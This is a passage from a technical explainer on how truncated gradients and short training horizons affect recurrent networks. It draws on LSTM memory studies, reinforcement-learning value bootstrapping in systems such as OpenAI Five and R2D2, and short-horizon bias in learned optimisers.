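Finding a cell that tracks quotations also doesn't establish how well the network uses it to predict. Karpathy and colleagues measured prediction of closing braces in the Linux code, comparing the LSTM with a model that sees only the last 20 characters. The LSTM's advantage grew with the distance to the matching opening brace, up to about 60 characters, and then slowly shrank. The decline began before the 100-character cutoff, which suggests that holding the information was difficult. Truncation may still have contributed, because if training used ordinary blocks of 100 characters, an opening and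 a closing brace 60 characters apart would fall within the same block only 40% of the time.

### Practice at one length

When weights are shared across time, a learned rule can extend to longer gaps, but this isn't guaranteed. Ke and colleagues trained an LSTM on the copying task with *T* = 100 using full BPTT, then tested it on longer delays without further training. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34% at *T* = 200 and 25% at *T* = 300, while the model with sparse attentive backtracking still scored 95% and 83%. The ordinary LSTM had trained without a gradient cutoff, but on only one delay, and a solution that works only for that delay satisfies the training loss as well as a general one.

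Tang and Glass (2018), in *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition*, found the same weakness in networks that label recorded speech. Their LSTM assigned each frame, a short slice of audio, to a class of sound smaller than a phoneme. They trained it on windows of 40 frames, starting each window from a zero state and having the network produce one label at the end. It mislabelled 31% of frames when tested the same way, but 80% when run continuously through a recording, as such networks normally are.

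When Tang and Glass had the network label 15 consecutive frames in each window instead of one, its error in continuous use fell to 33%, compared with 29% for an LSTM that had run continuously during training. To label several frames in a row, the network had to keep its state usable at a range of distances from the start of the window, and this modest variety was enough for it to cope with much longer recordings. The effect depended on the task. For whole words, continuous use raised the error from 32% to 57%, and training on 15 consecutive labels brought it down to 31%. For phonemes, continuous use did no harm even with one label per window.

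Stateful training provides this kind of practice automatically, because later segments begin in states the network reached after a long run. Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, used it to train LSTMs that predict the screen of an Atari game from the player's actions. Computer memory limited backpropagation to at most 20 steps. To train on longer runs, they chained two or five segments of 15 steps, carrying the state across each boundary and stopping the gradient there.

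When the network ran on its own predictions during training, chaining segments improved its accuracy far into the future, with most of the gain coming from the second segment. The improvement was very large in the game Riverraid, because the model could now predict what happens after the player loses a jet. Chaining also reduced accuracy over the next few steps, severely in some games when five segments were used. In Pong and Seaquest, chaining made no difference when the network received the real previous frame for all or most of the training run.

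Chiappa and colleagues tested whether the chained model did better simply because it had seen more of the game. They gave an unchained model 25 real frames before it had to predict 15, so that it covered the same 40 steps as a chained model with 10 real frames and two segments. The unchained model did not improve as much. They conclude that training can encourage long-term accuracy without gradients that cover the whole run.

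This benefit is different from remembering a cue. The losses in the second segment correct the network in situations where its earlier errors have already accumulated, and they adjust the same weights it uses everywhere else. So the simulators are good evidence that truncated training can improve behaviour far beyond the truncation length, but weaker evidence on whether it can teach a network to store a particular fact. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) suggests that more recent recurrent models, such as Mamba, also benefit from training with carried-over states.

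### How far back language models looked

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier text LSTM language models used in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They trained a strong model of the time on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a truncation length of around 70 tokens. At test time they gave it only the most recent tokens and increased their number until its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, was within about 1% of the value with unlimited context. This took about 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2, or two to three and a half times the truncation length.

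The model seems to have retained the topic of the more distant text but not its word order. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back didn't affect its predictions, but replacing them with words from elsewhere did. For words whose only earlier occurrence was more than 50 tokens back, removing that occurrence raised perplexity by 2%, while removing all the distant text raised it by 12%.

Truncation doesn't seem to have caused the limit of about 200 tokens. When Khandelwal and colleagues trained further models with different truncation lengths, the amount of context the models used stayed the same. Very short truncation lengths do increase test error, but only moderately, even in the extreme case. When Ke and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict characters in the Penn Treebank, the test error was 1.47 bits per character with a truncation length of 1, 1.40 with a length of 20, and 1.36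 with full BPTT over sequences of 100 characters.

Vanishing gradients are a more plausible cause. Aicher and colleagues measured gradients in LSTMs trained on the same two collections and found that, on average, they shrank geometrically at long delays. When gradients shrink this way, moving the cutoff from 70 tokens to 300 adds little to the training signal. But the direction of cause and effect is unclear, because a trained network's gradients will also be small at long delays if it has found nothing useful there.

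Some evidence suggests that distant words may not help much. Khandelwal and colleagues discuss a model by Chelba and others that was only about 8% worse with 13 tokens of context than with unlimited context. Their own model got 25% worse when they cut its context to 13 tokens at test time. They attribute the difference to Chelba's model having been trained with restricted context. If so, part of the 25% reflects the mismatch between training and testing rather than the value of the missing words.

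But the distant text contained useful information that the LSTM failed to use. Khandelwal and colleagues added a cache, a lookup that raises the probability of words that followed a similar state earlier. For words that had appeared only in the distant text, perplexity without the cache was 28% higher on the Penn Treebank and 53% higher on WikiText-2. LSTMs sometimes failed to use nearby text too. Karpathy and colleagues noticed that if their network failed to predict the name "Mary" the first time, it nearly always made the same errors on the next occurrence, even when that came only a few words later, too soon for the 100-character cutoff to explain the errors.

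The best explanation probably combines two factors. The nearest few sentences provide most of what helps to predict the next word, and a fixed-size state trained with fading gradients captured the topic of earlier text but not its exact words. The figure of 200 tokens is now mainly of historical interest because it describes LSTMs trained on one or two million words, and most language models since then have been transformers, which can look up earlier tokens directly.

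Experiments from this period still help show which dependencies a network can learn despite truncation. Ordinary text suits truncated training well because most of its long dependencies also occur in short versions. Quotations, brackets and topics come in all lengths, so a network can learn to store them from examples short enough for the gradient to span, and then keep them for longer. It cannot learn this way when a dependency occurs only at long range, like the digits in the copying task or the cue in a corridor of fixed length. The network may still learn such a dependency if its initial weights happen to preserve a trace of the earlier input, or if another loss, like the reconstruction loss of Trinh and colleagues, requires it to store the same information.

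## How value estimates carry reward past the cutoff in reinforcement learning

PPO, which outperformed backpropagation through the simulator in the Ant experiment, credits actions using estimates of the return. Through these estimates, a reward can affect what the agent learns to do many steps earlier, even if no gradient connects the reward to those actions and each update spans only one step.

### Discounting and bootstrapping

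If *r_{t+1}* is the reward for the action at step *t*, the discounted return is

*G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + …*

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. After 200 steps, the weight is about 0.13 if γ = 0.99 and about 0.82 if γ = 0.999. Its half-life is 69 steps in the first case and 693 in the second. A common summary of the reward horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the delay at which the weight has fallen to about 0.37. This is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999.

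The value of a situation *s*, written *V(s)*, is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its current policy. One way to learn it is to finish each episode and use the actual return as the training target. That means waiting for the end, and the returns may vary a great deal from one episode to the next. The *n*-step return counts only the next *n* rewards and fills in the rest with the agent's own estimate:

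*G_t^(n) = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1)·r_{t+n} + γ^n·V(s_{t+n})*

Bootstrapping means training a value estimate towards a target that contains a later estimate, as this one does. With *n* = 1, the update is

*V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α·[r_{t+1} + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]*

where α is the step size. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error. If it is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and training makes that action more probable. The learner treats the target as a fixed number, so the update sends no gradient through the later estimate.

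A one-step update can still account for rewards many steps away, because its target includes the estimated value of the next state, weighted by the discount factor γ. When γ is close to 1, this estimate summarises what the agent has learned about all the rewards that follow. Some AI safety proposals call for γ = 0, which removes the estimate from the target so that only the immediate reward counts.

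### A reward's path back along a chain

Suppose an agent moves forward through a chain of 100 states, numbered 0 to 99, one state per step, and earns a reward of 1 when it leaves state 99. All value estimates start at zero, and the agent applies the one-step update at each state as it goes, with α = 1.

On the first pass, only *V*(99) changes, to 1, because the agent updated *V*(98) while *V*(99) was still zero. On the second pass, *V*(98) becomes γ, on the third *V*(97) becomes γ², and on the hundredth *V*(0) becomes γ^99. The reward's influence moves back one state per pass, so after a hundred passes it reaches a state 99 steps before the last one, even though each update has a credit horizon of only one step.

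Suppose that after training the agent can either follow the chain or take a prize of 0.2 at state 0, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, *V*(0) is still zero after 99 passes, so the agent takes the prize. After 100 passes, *V*(0) is 0.37, so it follows the chain. With γ = 0.9, *V*(0) never rises above 0.00003, so the agent takes the prize however long it trains. The discount therefore still limits which delayed rewards the agent will pursue, even though the length of the update doesn't.

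Longer returns speed this up. With 20-step returns, the reward moves back 20 states per pass and reaches state 0 on the fifth pass. A learner that stores the walk and updates its states in reverse order needs only one pass, even with one-step updates.

### When the value depends on the cue

The chain works because the agent can observe which state it is in. In the corridor, the cue disappears after step 0, so the value estimate can depend on it only through the recurrent state. Whether bootstrapping can train a network to store the cue there depends on the prizes. The following is an argument, not an experimental result.

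Assume truncated BPTT in which every loss corrects the 20 most recent steps. Until the turn there is no reward, so at each step the value loss trains the network to predict γ times its own next estimate. This gives the network a reason to keep the cue only if the best prediction differs between a left cue and a right cue. Apart from discounting, that prediction is the probability of a correct turn multiplied by the prize for it:

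| Prizes and behaviour | Expected prize after a left cue | Expected prize after a right cue |
|---|---|---|
| Both prizes 1, agent guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both prizes 1, agent always correct | 1 | 1 |
| Both prizes 1, agent always turns left | 1 | 0 |
| Left prize 4, right prize 1, agent guesses | 2 | 0.5 |
| Left prize 4, right prize 1, agent always correct | 4 | 1 |

With equal prizes, an agent that guesses has the same expected reward after either cue, and so does an agent that always turns correctly. Storing the cue would therefore not make the value predictions any more accurate. Estimating a separate value for each action, as Q-learning does, doesn't help. The value of turning left at the junction depends on the cue, but the value of walking forward one step earlier depends only on the value of the better turn, which is the same for either cue.

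There is an exception early in training. An agent that happens to favour the left will win more often after left cues, so remembering the cue reduces its value loss. This benefit fades as the agent becomes equally accurate after both cues.

Remembering the cue raises the agent's win rate from 50% to 100%, but the value loss trains the network to predict values accurately, not to reach states with high values. Actions do get credit for leading to high values. If the agent had to write the cue on a notepad, and already knew how to use the note, bootstrapping could reinforce the writing even with equal prizes. An ordinary recurrent network updates its memory as part of its computation, without choosing an action, so only a gradient can correct those updates.

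When the prizes are unequal, value estimates can carry information about reward back past the cutoff in stages. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose the state near the junction still holds a faint trace of the cue. The losses there train the network to strengthen and read that trace, until its estimate at step 80 is close to the correct value, about 3.3 after a left cue and 0.8 after a right cue. Estimates around step 80 serve as targets for the steps just before, whose losses reach back to about step 60. Those steps in turn supply targets for earlier ones. Eventually the losses at steps 0 to 19 also have targets that depend on the cue, and their gradients reach step 0, so the network learns to store the cue there. The agent can then use the stored cue to choose which way to turn.

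The relay works only if the state already holds some trace of the cue. If the state at the junction holds none, neither the value estimates nor the one-step targets depend on the cue. Actual returns avoid this problem because a return of at least 82 steps from step 19 includes the prize itself, so it differs between the two cues from the first episode. Long returns can therefore start a memory of the cue, which one-step bootstrapping could only strengthen once it existed.

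### Sixteen steps of gradient and ten minutes of reward

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, is the best-known case of a short gradient window combined with a long reward horizon. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps. Each of the five characters had a copy of the same LSTM, trained with PPO and truncated BPTT over 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games.

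Berner and colleagues express the reward horizon in seconds, as *H = T/(1 − γ)*, where *T* = 0.133 seconds is the length of a step. They raised it from 60 to 840 seconds over ten months of training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the discount factor for the 840-second horizon as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. At that discount factor, a reward's weight halves after about 4,370 steps, or 9.7 minutes, which is more than 270 times the gradient window.

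| Horizon *H* | Half-life | Weight of a reward ten minutes away | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 42 s | 0.00005 | Start of the original run |
| 180 s | 125 s | 0.04 | Start of a second run, "Rerun" |
| 360 s | 250 s | 0.19 | End of Rerun |
| 840 s | 582 s | 0.49 | End of the original run |

The training method averaged *n*-step returns of different lengths, about 20 steps (under three seconds) on average. A reward that came minutes after an action could therefore be credited to that action only through a long series of value estimates, much like the reward on the chain.

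Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a reward horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with several different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though with diminishing returns. The gradient window in both full-scale runs was 16 steps, or two seconds, so this cutoff evidently didn't prevent the agent from benefiting from a reward horizon of minutes. The very longest horizon wasn't essential, since Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds.

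The same principle let the network predict who would win. Training data arrived in segments of about 30 seconds, most of which ended long before the result was known. The label was the actual result for the last segment of a game, and the network's own prediction at the segment's end for every other segment. Information about the result therefore moved back one segment at a time, and Berner and colleagues found the trained predictions reasonably accurate and well calibrated. They also trained small add-on networks to predict from the LSTM's state which enemy buildings a character would soon help to destroy. These networks sent no gradient into the LSTM, so they could use only information its state already contained. In one match against the champions, the predictions for several characters rose as they approached a tower and fell when opponents drove them off.

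OpenAI Five is much weaker evidence about memory. At every step, it received some 16,000 numbers describing the game. When an enemy character moved out of sight, the software kept supplying its last visible position and the time since the agent last saw it. The current input therefore contained much of what a player would have to remember. The agent also earned rewards for intermediate events such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues say these rewards were important for successful training. The victory shows that value estimates can carry reward far past a gradient cutoff when the current input reveals most of the situation, but not that they would have taught the LSTM to store a cue seen only once.

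The agent's style of play is mixed evidence of short-sightedness. Early in training, it prioritized large fights over gathering resources for later. This fits a 60-second horizon, but lack of skill could also explain it. The final agent gathered resources when behind, but still used items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than humans, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Given the agent's results, using them readily may have been good play.

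### Replaying the middle of an episode

OpenAI Five trained mostly on games it had just played, but many other agents keep old experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. A recurrent agent needs a starting state for each stored sequence, which may begin in the middle of an episode. Starting from zero erases the agent's memory of what came earlier in the episode. Reusing the state saved during play preserves that memory, but the weights have changed since, so the network may no longer process the state correctly.

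Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and designed their agent, R2D2, to reduce it. R2D2 estimates a value for each action and begins each training sequence with a burn-in phase, so that the current weights produce the starting state. Using the same architecture and training settings for every game, R2D2 quadrupled the previous best score on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

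Burn-in repairs the state at the start of a segment but doesn't let later losses correct earlier segments, as Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*. They argue that a network is unlikely to learn dependencies longer than a segment if no gradient crosses the boundary. The adding task and the quotation cells show that this claim is too strong for supervised learning when the state carries over between segments. The unequal corridor suggests another way to learn such dependencies in reinforcement learning.

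Experiments by Morad and colleagues suggest that training on segments of episodes hurts learning. They replaced the segments with whole episodes laid end to end, using recurrent networks whose updates can run in parallel over a long sequence. Agents learned from less experience and earned higher returns, and the comparison showed that segments had degraded the value estimates. The new method also removes the blank padding that segments need, so the gradient cutoffs may not account for the whole difference.

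Engineers still use stateful training with gradient cutoffs. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) describes a robot policy trained this way, whose memory resets only when an episode ends.

### Agents trained without a gradient cutoff

Real-time recurrent learning, which needs no gradient cutoffs, becomes practical if each memory unit feeds back only into itself, because most weights then affect the memory of just one unit. Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, used a one-layer LSTM of this kind, which reduces the computation per step from the fourth power of the number of units to the square. On two memory tasks in DMLab, a set of 3D environments, their agent matched or beat the R2D2 and IMPALA agents after fewer than 1.2 billion frames of experience, compared with 10 billion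 for the other two. But the agents differed in design as well as in their gradients, so the result doesn't show how much the cutoff mattered.

*Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, White and colleagues, 2024) varied the truncation length directly. Its recurrent trace units store memory as pairs of numbers and rotate and shrink each pair at every step, so exact gradients take little computation. In the main prediction task, modelled on animal learning, a second signal follows a cue after a delay, and the agent must predict the discounted return from the second signal. This resembles the corridor with unequal prizes, because the correct value depends on the cue.

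The predictions of a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, improved as the truncation length increased if the network stayed the same size, but this required more computation. When Elelimy and colleagues fixed the computation per step, a longer truncation length meant a smaller network, and both the GRU and a linear recurrent network performed worse than trace units at every setting.

Truncation doesn't explain the whole gap. Elelimy and colleagues also ran the GRU with a truncation length of 45, longer than the greatest delay between the two signals, and allowed it more computation than the trace units. The GRU still did worse than the trace units at every size. The linear network could eventually match the trace units under these conditions, so the choice of architecture matters even when the gradient covers the whole delay.

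In another test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target whose position it saw only at the start of the episode. Nonlinear trace units did best, but the GRU with truncated BPTT did about as well as linear trace units. The GRU's success fits the pattern from supervised learning, because the arm needs the target's position from its first movement onwards, so the same memory is useful at both short and long delays.

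### Errors that build up on the way back

On the chain, each update copied the next value exactly, but a neural network makes a small error each time. The next update copies that error along with the value. With no discounting, if every one-step update overestimated by 0.01, the estimate 500 steps from the reward would be too high by 5.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained Q-learning agents on chains of 256 to 4,096 states with either one-step or 64-step returns. In a 512-state chain, the reward has to pass through about 512 estimates with one-step returns, but only 8 with 64-step returns.

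The one-step agents' performance fell faster as the chains grew longer. Both kinds of agent had similar TD errors, meaning that their successive value estimates were about equally consistent, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and these errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated robot tasks where agents learned only from recorded behaviour, with up to a billion steps of it, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and a network with 591 million weights still fell well short on the hardest. Changing one of the methods only to use *n*-step returns improved it substantially on many of the tasks. Success on the hardest task, moving eight cubes, also required splitting the policy into a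 part that chooses subgoals and a part that reaches them. SHARSA, which combines *n*-step returns with this split, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them.

Park and colleagues use "horizon reduction" to mean shortening the series of estimates through which a reward has to pass, not making agents care less about distant goals. Their *n*-step returns credit each action with real rewards further into the future than one-step returns do. But the target then includes whatever the recorded player did over those *n* steps, so a good move gets a low score if the player wandered about afterwards. SHARSA therefore works best when the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches.

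*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can fail more fundamentally, because the training objective may not distinguish an optimal policy from a worse one, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data. For example, if the objective counts only rewards within a segment, two policies that differ at step 0 and earn different rewards at step 100 can score the same. A value estimate at the end of each segment can restore the difference, but only if the estimate is right. The two papers are compatible, since this one proves that information can be lost and the other found that, on its tasks, shorter series of estimates were worth the risk.

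### From nearby goals to distant ones

Training an agent only over short distances need not limit it to short distances. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal location as part of their input. Such an agent shows horizon generalisation if learning to reach nearby goals makes it better at reaching distant ones.

Myers and colleagues base their explanation on a learned distance *d(s, g)*, which reflects how hard it is to get from *s* to *g*. It obeys the triangle inequality, *d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)*, so going through a waypoint *w* is never shorter than the direct distance. The distance from *s* to *g* may differ from the distance back. An agent that always takes the action that brings it closest to its goal can then act the same way whether its target is the goal or a waypoint on the best route there. If it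 can handle every trip of length *c*, it can handle trips of length 2*c* by way of their midpoints, then 4*c*, and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that if such an agent is optimal for all nearby pairs of start and goal, it is optimal for all pairs.

Learned distances are imperfect, so an agent loses some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues call the fraction that remains η. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for some neural networks and about 0.8 for a design that builds in the triangle inequality. At eight times the training distance, which is three doublings, an agent would keep about 13% of its success with η = 0.5 and 51% with η = 0.8.

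They also trained several kinds of agent to steer a simulated four-legged robot towards goals at most 10 metres away, then tested them on more distant ones. Some of the ability carried over, but no agent generalised perfectly, and the amount depended on both the learning algorithm and the network design. One-step value learning should in principle also generalise to more distant goals, because it can join two recorded trips that share a point into a route the agent never travelled. This is guaranteed when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and has enough data, but neural networks fall short of it in practice.

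The theorem requires good performance on short trips everywhere, including near the distant goals, and assumes the agent can see the full state of its environment. An agent that trains only on the first 20 steps of the corridor meets neither condition, since it never practises near the junction and can't see the cue from there.

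## Learned optimisers tuned on short runs

A short horizon most clearly produces greedy behaviour when engineers use short runs to tune the procedure that trains a neural network. The best behaviour over a short run can be a bad start to a long one, unlike in the corridor, where walking forward is the right start whether the episode lasts 20 steps or 100.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Engineers can choose it by hand or by meta-optimisation, which adjusts it to improve the results of trial training runs. They can also meta-train a learned optimiser, a small neural network that takes gradients as input and outputs weight changes. Meta-optimisation and meta-training both need thousands of trial runs, so each trial is usually far shorter than the real run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named the resulting preference for quick gains "short-horizon bias"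 in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*.

### One steep direction and one flat one

Wu and colleagues analyse a simple model, the noisy quadratic. The loss is a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. At each step the learner sees the bowl with its lowest point randomly shifted, much as small batches of data give a slightly wrong gradient. In direction *i*, let *h_i* be the curvature, *σ_i²* the variance of the shifts, and *A_i* the average squared distance from the true minimum. Without momentum, a step with learning rate α changes *A_i* as follows:

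*A_i ← (1 − α·h_i)²·A_i + (α·h_i·σ_i)²*

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is noise that the step adds. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is ½·Σ *h_i·A_i*. The greedy learning rate minimises this loss after the very next step:

*α = Σ h_i²·A_i / Σ h_i³·(A_i + σ_i²)*

Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and *σ_i²* = 1 in both. Let *A* start at 10 in the steep direction and 1,000 in the flat one, so each contributes 5 to the loss. The first greedy learning rate is 0.92, which removes most of the error in the steep direction.

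The trade-off appears at the second step. A learning rate of 1 would reduce the flat loss by 0.10 but leave the steep loss at 0.50, all of it due to noise. The greedy learning rate, 0.53, reduces the flat loss by only 0.05 but lowers the steep loss to 0.24. The immediate gain on the steep loss is more than five times the progress given up on the flat loss. The same trade-off recurs at every step, so the greedy learning rate falls to 0.2 by the tenth step and about 0.1 by the 250th.

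The table compares this with a schedule that holds the learning rate at 1 for 200 steps and then at 0.1 for 50.

| Steps taken | Greedy: total loss | Greedy: flat part | High, then low: total loss | High, then low: flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.36 | 4.91 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| 5 | 4.87 | 4.76 | 5.02 | 4.52 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

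The greedy schedule has the lower loss for the first seven steps but ends with more than 20 times the loss of the other schedule. Noise in the steep direction can be left until late in training, because a few dozen steps at a low learning rate remove most of it. Progress in the flat direction takes hundreds of steps at a high learning rate, so it has to start earlier.

Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps, tuning momentum as well as the learning rate. The schedule optimised for final loss reached a loss of 4.25, while the greedy schedule reached 63.86. Even the best constant settings did better than the greedy schedule, at 42.19.

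The bias arises only when there is both noise and unequal curvature. On a quadratic without noise, the greedy choice of learning rate and momentum is optimal. With noise but the same curvature and noise in every direction, a single number, *A*, fully describes the learner's state, and it is always better to continue from a smaller *A*. Most neural network training has both noise and unequal curvature. Wu and colleagues suggest that using larger batches, or rescaling the directions to even out their curvature, might make short trial runs safe.

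### The same bias in neural networks

Wu and colleagues then tuned learning rates for real networks. In the offline experiment, they repeatedly trained a small network on the MNIST digits, tuning the initial learning rate and an exponent that set how fast it decayed, separately for runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best exponent for 100 steps was more than a hundred times the best one for 20,000, so the learning rate decayed much faster. When they used each schedule for 20,000 steps, the one tuned on 100 steps ended with over a thousand times the training loss of the one tuned on 20,000. Test error differed less, but the schedule tuned on 1,000 steps was still noticeably worse than those tuned on longer runs.

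In the online experiment, they trained networks on MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs, repeatedly adjusting the learning rate and momentum to minimise the expected loss five steps ahead. From widely varying starting values, the learning rate quickly became very small and progress slowed, leaving the network far behind one with a fixed, hand-tuned rate. When they removed the noise by using the same batch of data for all five steps, the learning rate instead became so large that training was unstable.

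Wu and colleagues used far more computation on tuning in these experiments than would be practical, because they wanted any failure to come from the objective rather than from incomplete tuning. A weaker tuner may do better if it gets stuck at a learning rate that happens to suit a long run. Improving the tuner then makes the final network worse, because the tuner gets closer to the short-run optimum. In the lecture *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization*, Grosse (2022), one of Wu's co-authors, notes that some papers wrongly reported success with this kind of tuning because the short objective hadn't been optimised well enough.

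Grosse expects the problem to affect any tuned system that can express a learning-rate schedule, even if it has no explicit setting for one. For example, a learned optimiser that shrinks its outputs over time has in effect learned a schedule.

### When an exact gradient doesn't help

Short-horizon bias differs from the bias caused by a gradient cutoff. Wu and colleagues computed the exact gradient of the five-step loss, but that loss left out everything after step five. A better gradient estimate would only lead more reliably to the wrong learning rate. With a gradient cutoff, the objective can still cover the whole run, and restoring the omitted terms would correct the gradient.

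A gradient cutoff can nevertheless produce the same behaviour as a short objective, as it did for the Ant robot. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) tuned the learning rate of Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, on MNIST runs of 10,000 steps. Gradient cutoffs divided each run into windows. The learning rate started at 0.001, close to the best value. With short windows, tuning lowered the rate and made the loss worse, while with windows of 1,000 steps or more it raised the rate and improved the loss. The truncated gradients, added up over the run, tended to point in the opposite direction to the true gradient.

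Truncation can also make derivatives more accurate. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, study how the solution an iterative algorithm settles on depends on its settings. Derivatives computed through the iterations can at first move away from the correct value, and leaving the early iterations out of the calculation reduces this error. This works when only the final solution matters, but a learning rate tuned for a training run of limited length matters because of the path it produces.

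### Longer trial runs

Backpropagating through thousands of training steps brings back exploding gradients, which makes it hard to fix the problem by lengthening the trial runs. In a single direction, each step multiplies the signal by 1 − α·*h*, which exceeds 1 in size when the curvature *h* is negative or the learning rate α is too high for the curvature. The outcome also becomes extremely sensitive to the optimiser's settings. In a one-dimensional example with two valleys, Metz and colleagues found that tiny changes in momentum could switch which valley the optimiser ended up in, so the final loss jumped almost discontinuously.

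They made the problem smoother by minimising the average loss over small random changes to the learned optimiser's weights. They estimated the gradient of this average both with and without backpropagation, and gave more weight to the less noisy estimate. Late in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagated estimate was about twenty orders of magnitude larger than that of the other.

They also increased the window length from 50 to 10,000 steps during meta-training, varying it randomly by up to 20%. The resulting optimiser trained small image classifiers in less wall-clock time than well-tuned conventional optimisers. Learned optimisers performed poorly when the window was fixed at 10 or 100 steps, and their results varied widely between attempts when it was fixed at 1,000.

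### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient without backpropagation. They run many copies of a system with slightly different random changes to its weights, then move the weights towards the changes that gave lower losses. Doing this over full runs is slow, because each run yields only one update. A truncated version updates after every window, but it draws new random changes for each window and credits that window's loss only to them, so it misses the effect of earlier changes on later losses.

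*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* corrects this with two modifications. Each copy continues from its own state at the end of the previous window, and the method credits each window's loss to the sum of all the changes that copy has received. If *ε_t* is the change in window *t*, *s* its standard deviation and *L_t* the window's loss, the gradient estimate is the average over copies of

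*(1/s²) · Σ_t (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_t) · L_t*

On average, this equals the gradient of the smoothed loss over the whole run, however short the windows, provided the underlying weights stay fixed during the run. In practice the weights change after every window, while the carried-over states still reflect older weights, so the updates have to be small.

The paper repeats the MNIST schedule problem from Wu and colleagues with runs of 5,000 steps and windows of 10 or 100 steps. Truncated evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, while the persistent version found the right one. The persistent version also produced better and more consistent learned optimisers when each window covered only 4 steps of a 1,000-step run. It therefore recovered the performance lost to short windows, but it still optimises a run of fixed length, so the bias can return if the real run is longer than the trial run.

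The drawback is the variance of the estimate. When the researchers divided a text sequence into more and more windows, the variance first fell and then grew in proportion to the number of windows. Adding the backpropagated gradient from the current window reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) describes a later method that also aims to reduce it.

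Reinforcement learning makes the trade-off between bias and variance harder, because changing how an agent learns also changes the experience it later learns from. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, studied a correction that credits earlier policies for the experience they produced. With truncated gradients, the correction led to better solutions but raised the variance, and it didn't always reduce the bias. Beyond a certain point, its variance exceeded that of evolution strategies. None of the methods they compared was good enough to tune complex learning rules over long runs.

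### Learned optimisers in 2025 and 2026

The largest attempt to avoid short horizons was VeLO, a learned optimiser from Google. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it by running each trial to completion and scoring the trial by its final loss, which took about 4,000 months of computation on TPUs, Google's AI chips. On 83 test tasks, VeLO always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. Unlike a greedy optimiser, it sometimes let the loss level off or even rise, then lowered it sharply near the end.

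For this to work, users must specify the total number of steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out. VeLO's trial runs lasted up to 200,000 steps, and its advantage shrank as real runs approached and passed that length. On one task, it beat a tuned optimiser up to about 150,000 steps, but beyond 200,000 its results got worse in absolute terms as well. Continuing a finished run was the worst of the options tested for extending training, and the loss tended to rise slowly.

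Recent work uses much less computation and separates the direction of each update from its size. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) first meta-trained an update rule, froze it, and then trained a second network to schedule the step size. This took 24 GPU-hours, and the schedules adapted to run lengths not seen in meta-training. But Celo did not generalise to large models, and its successor's developers blame the learned schedule.

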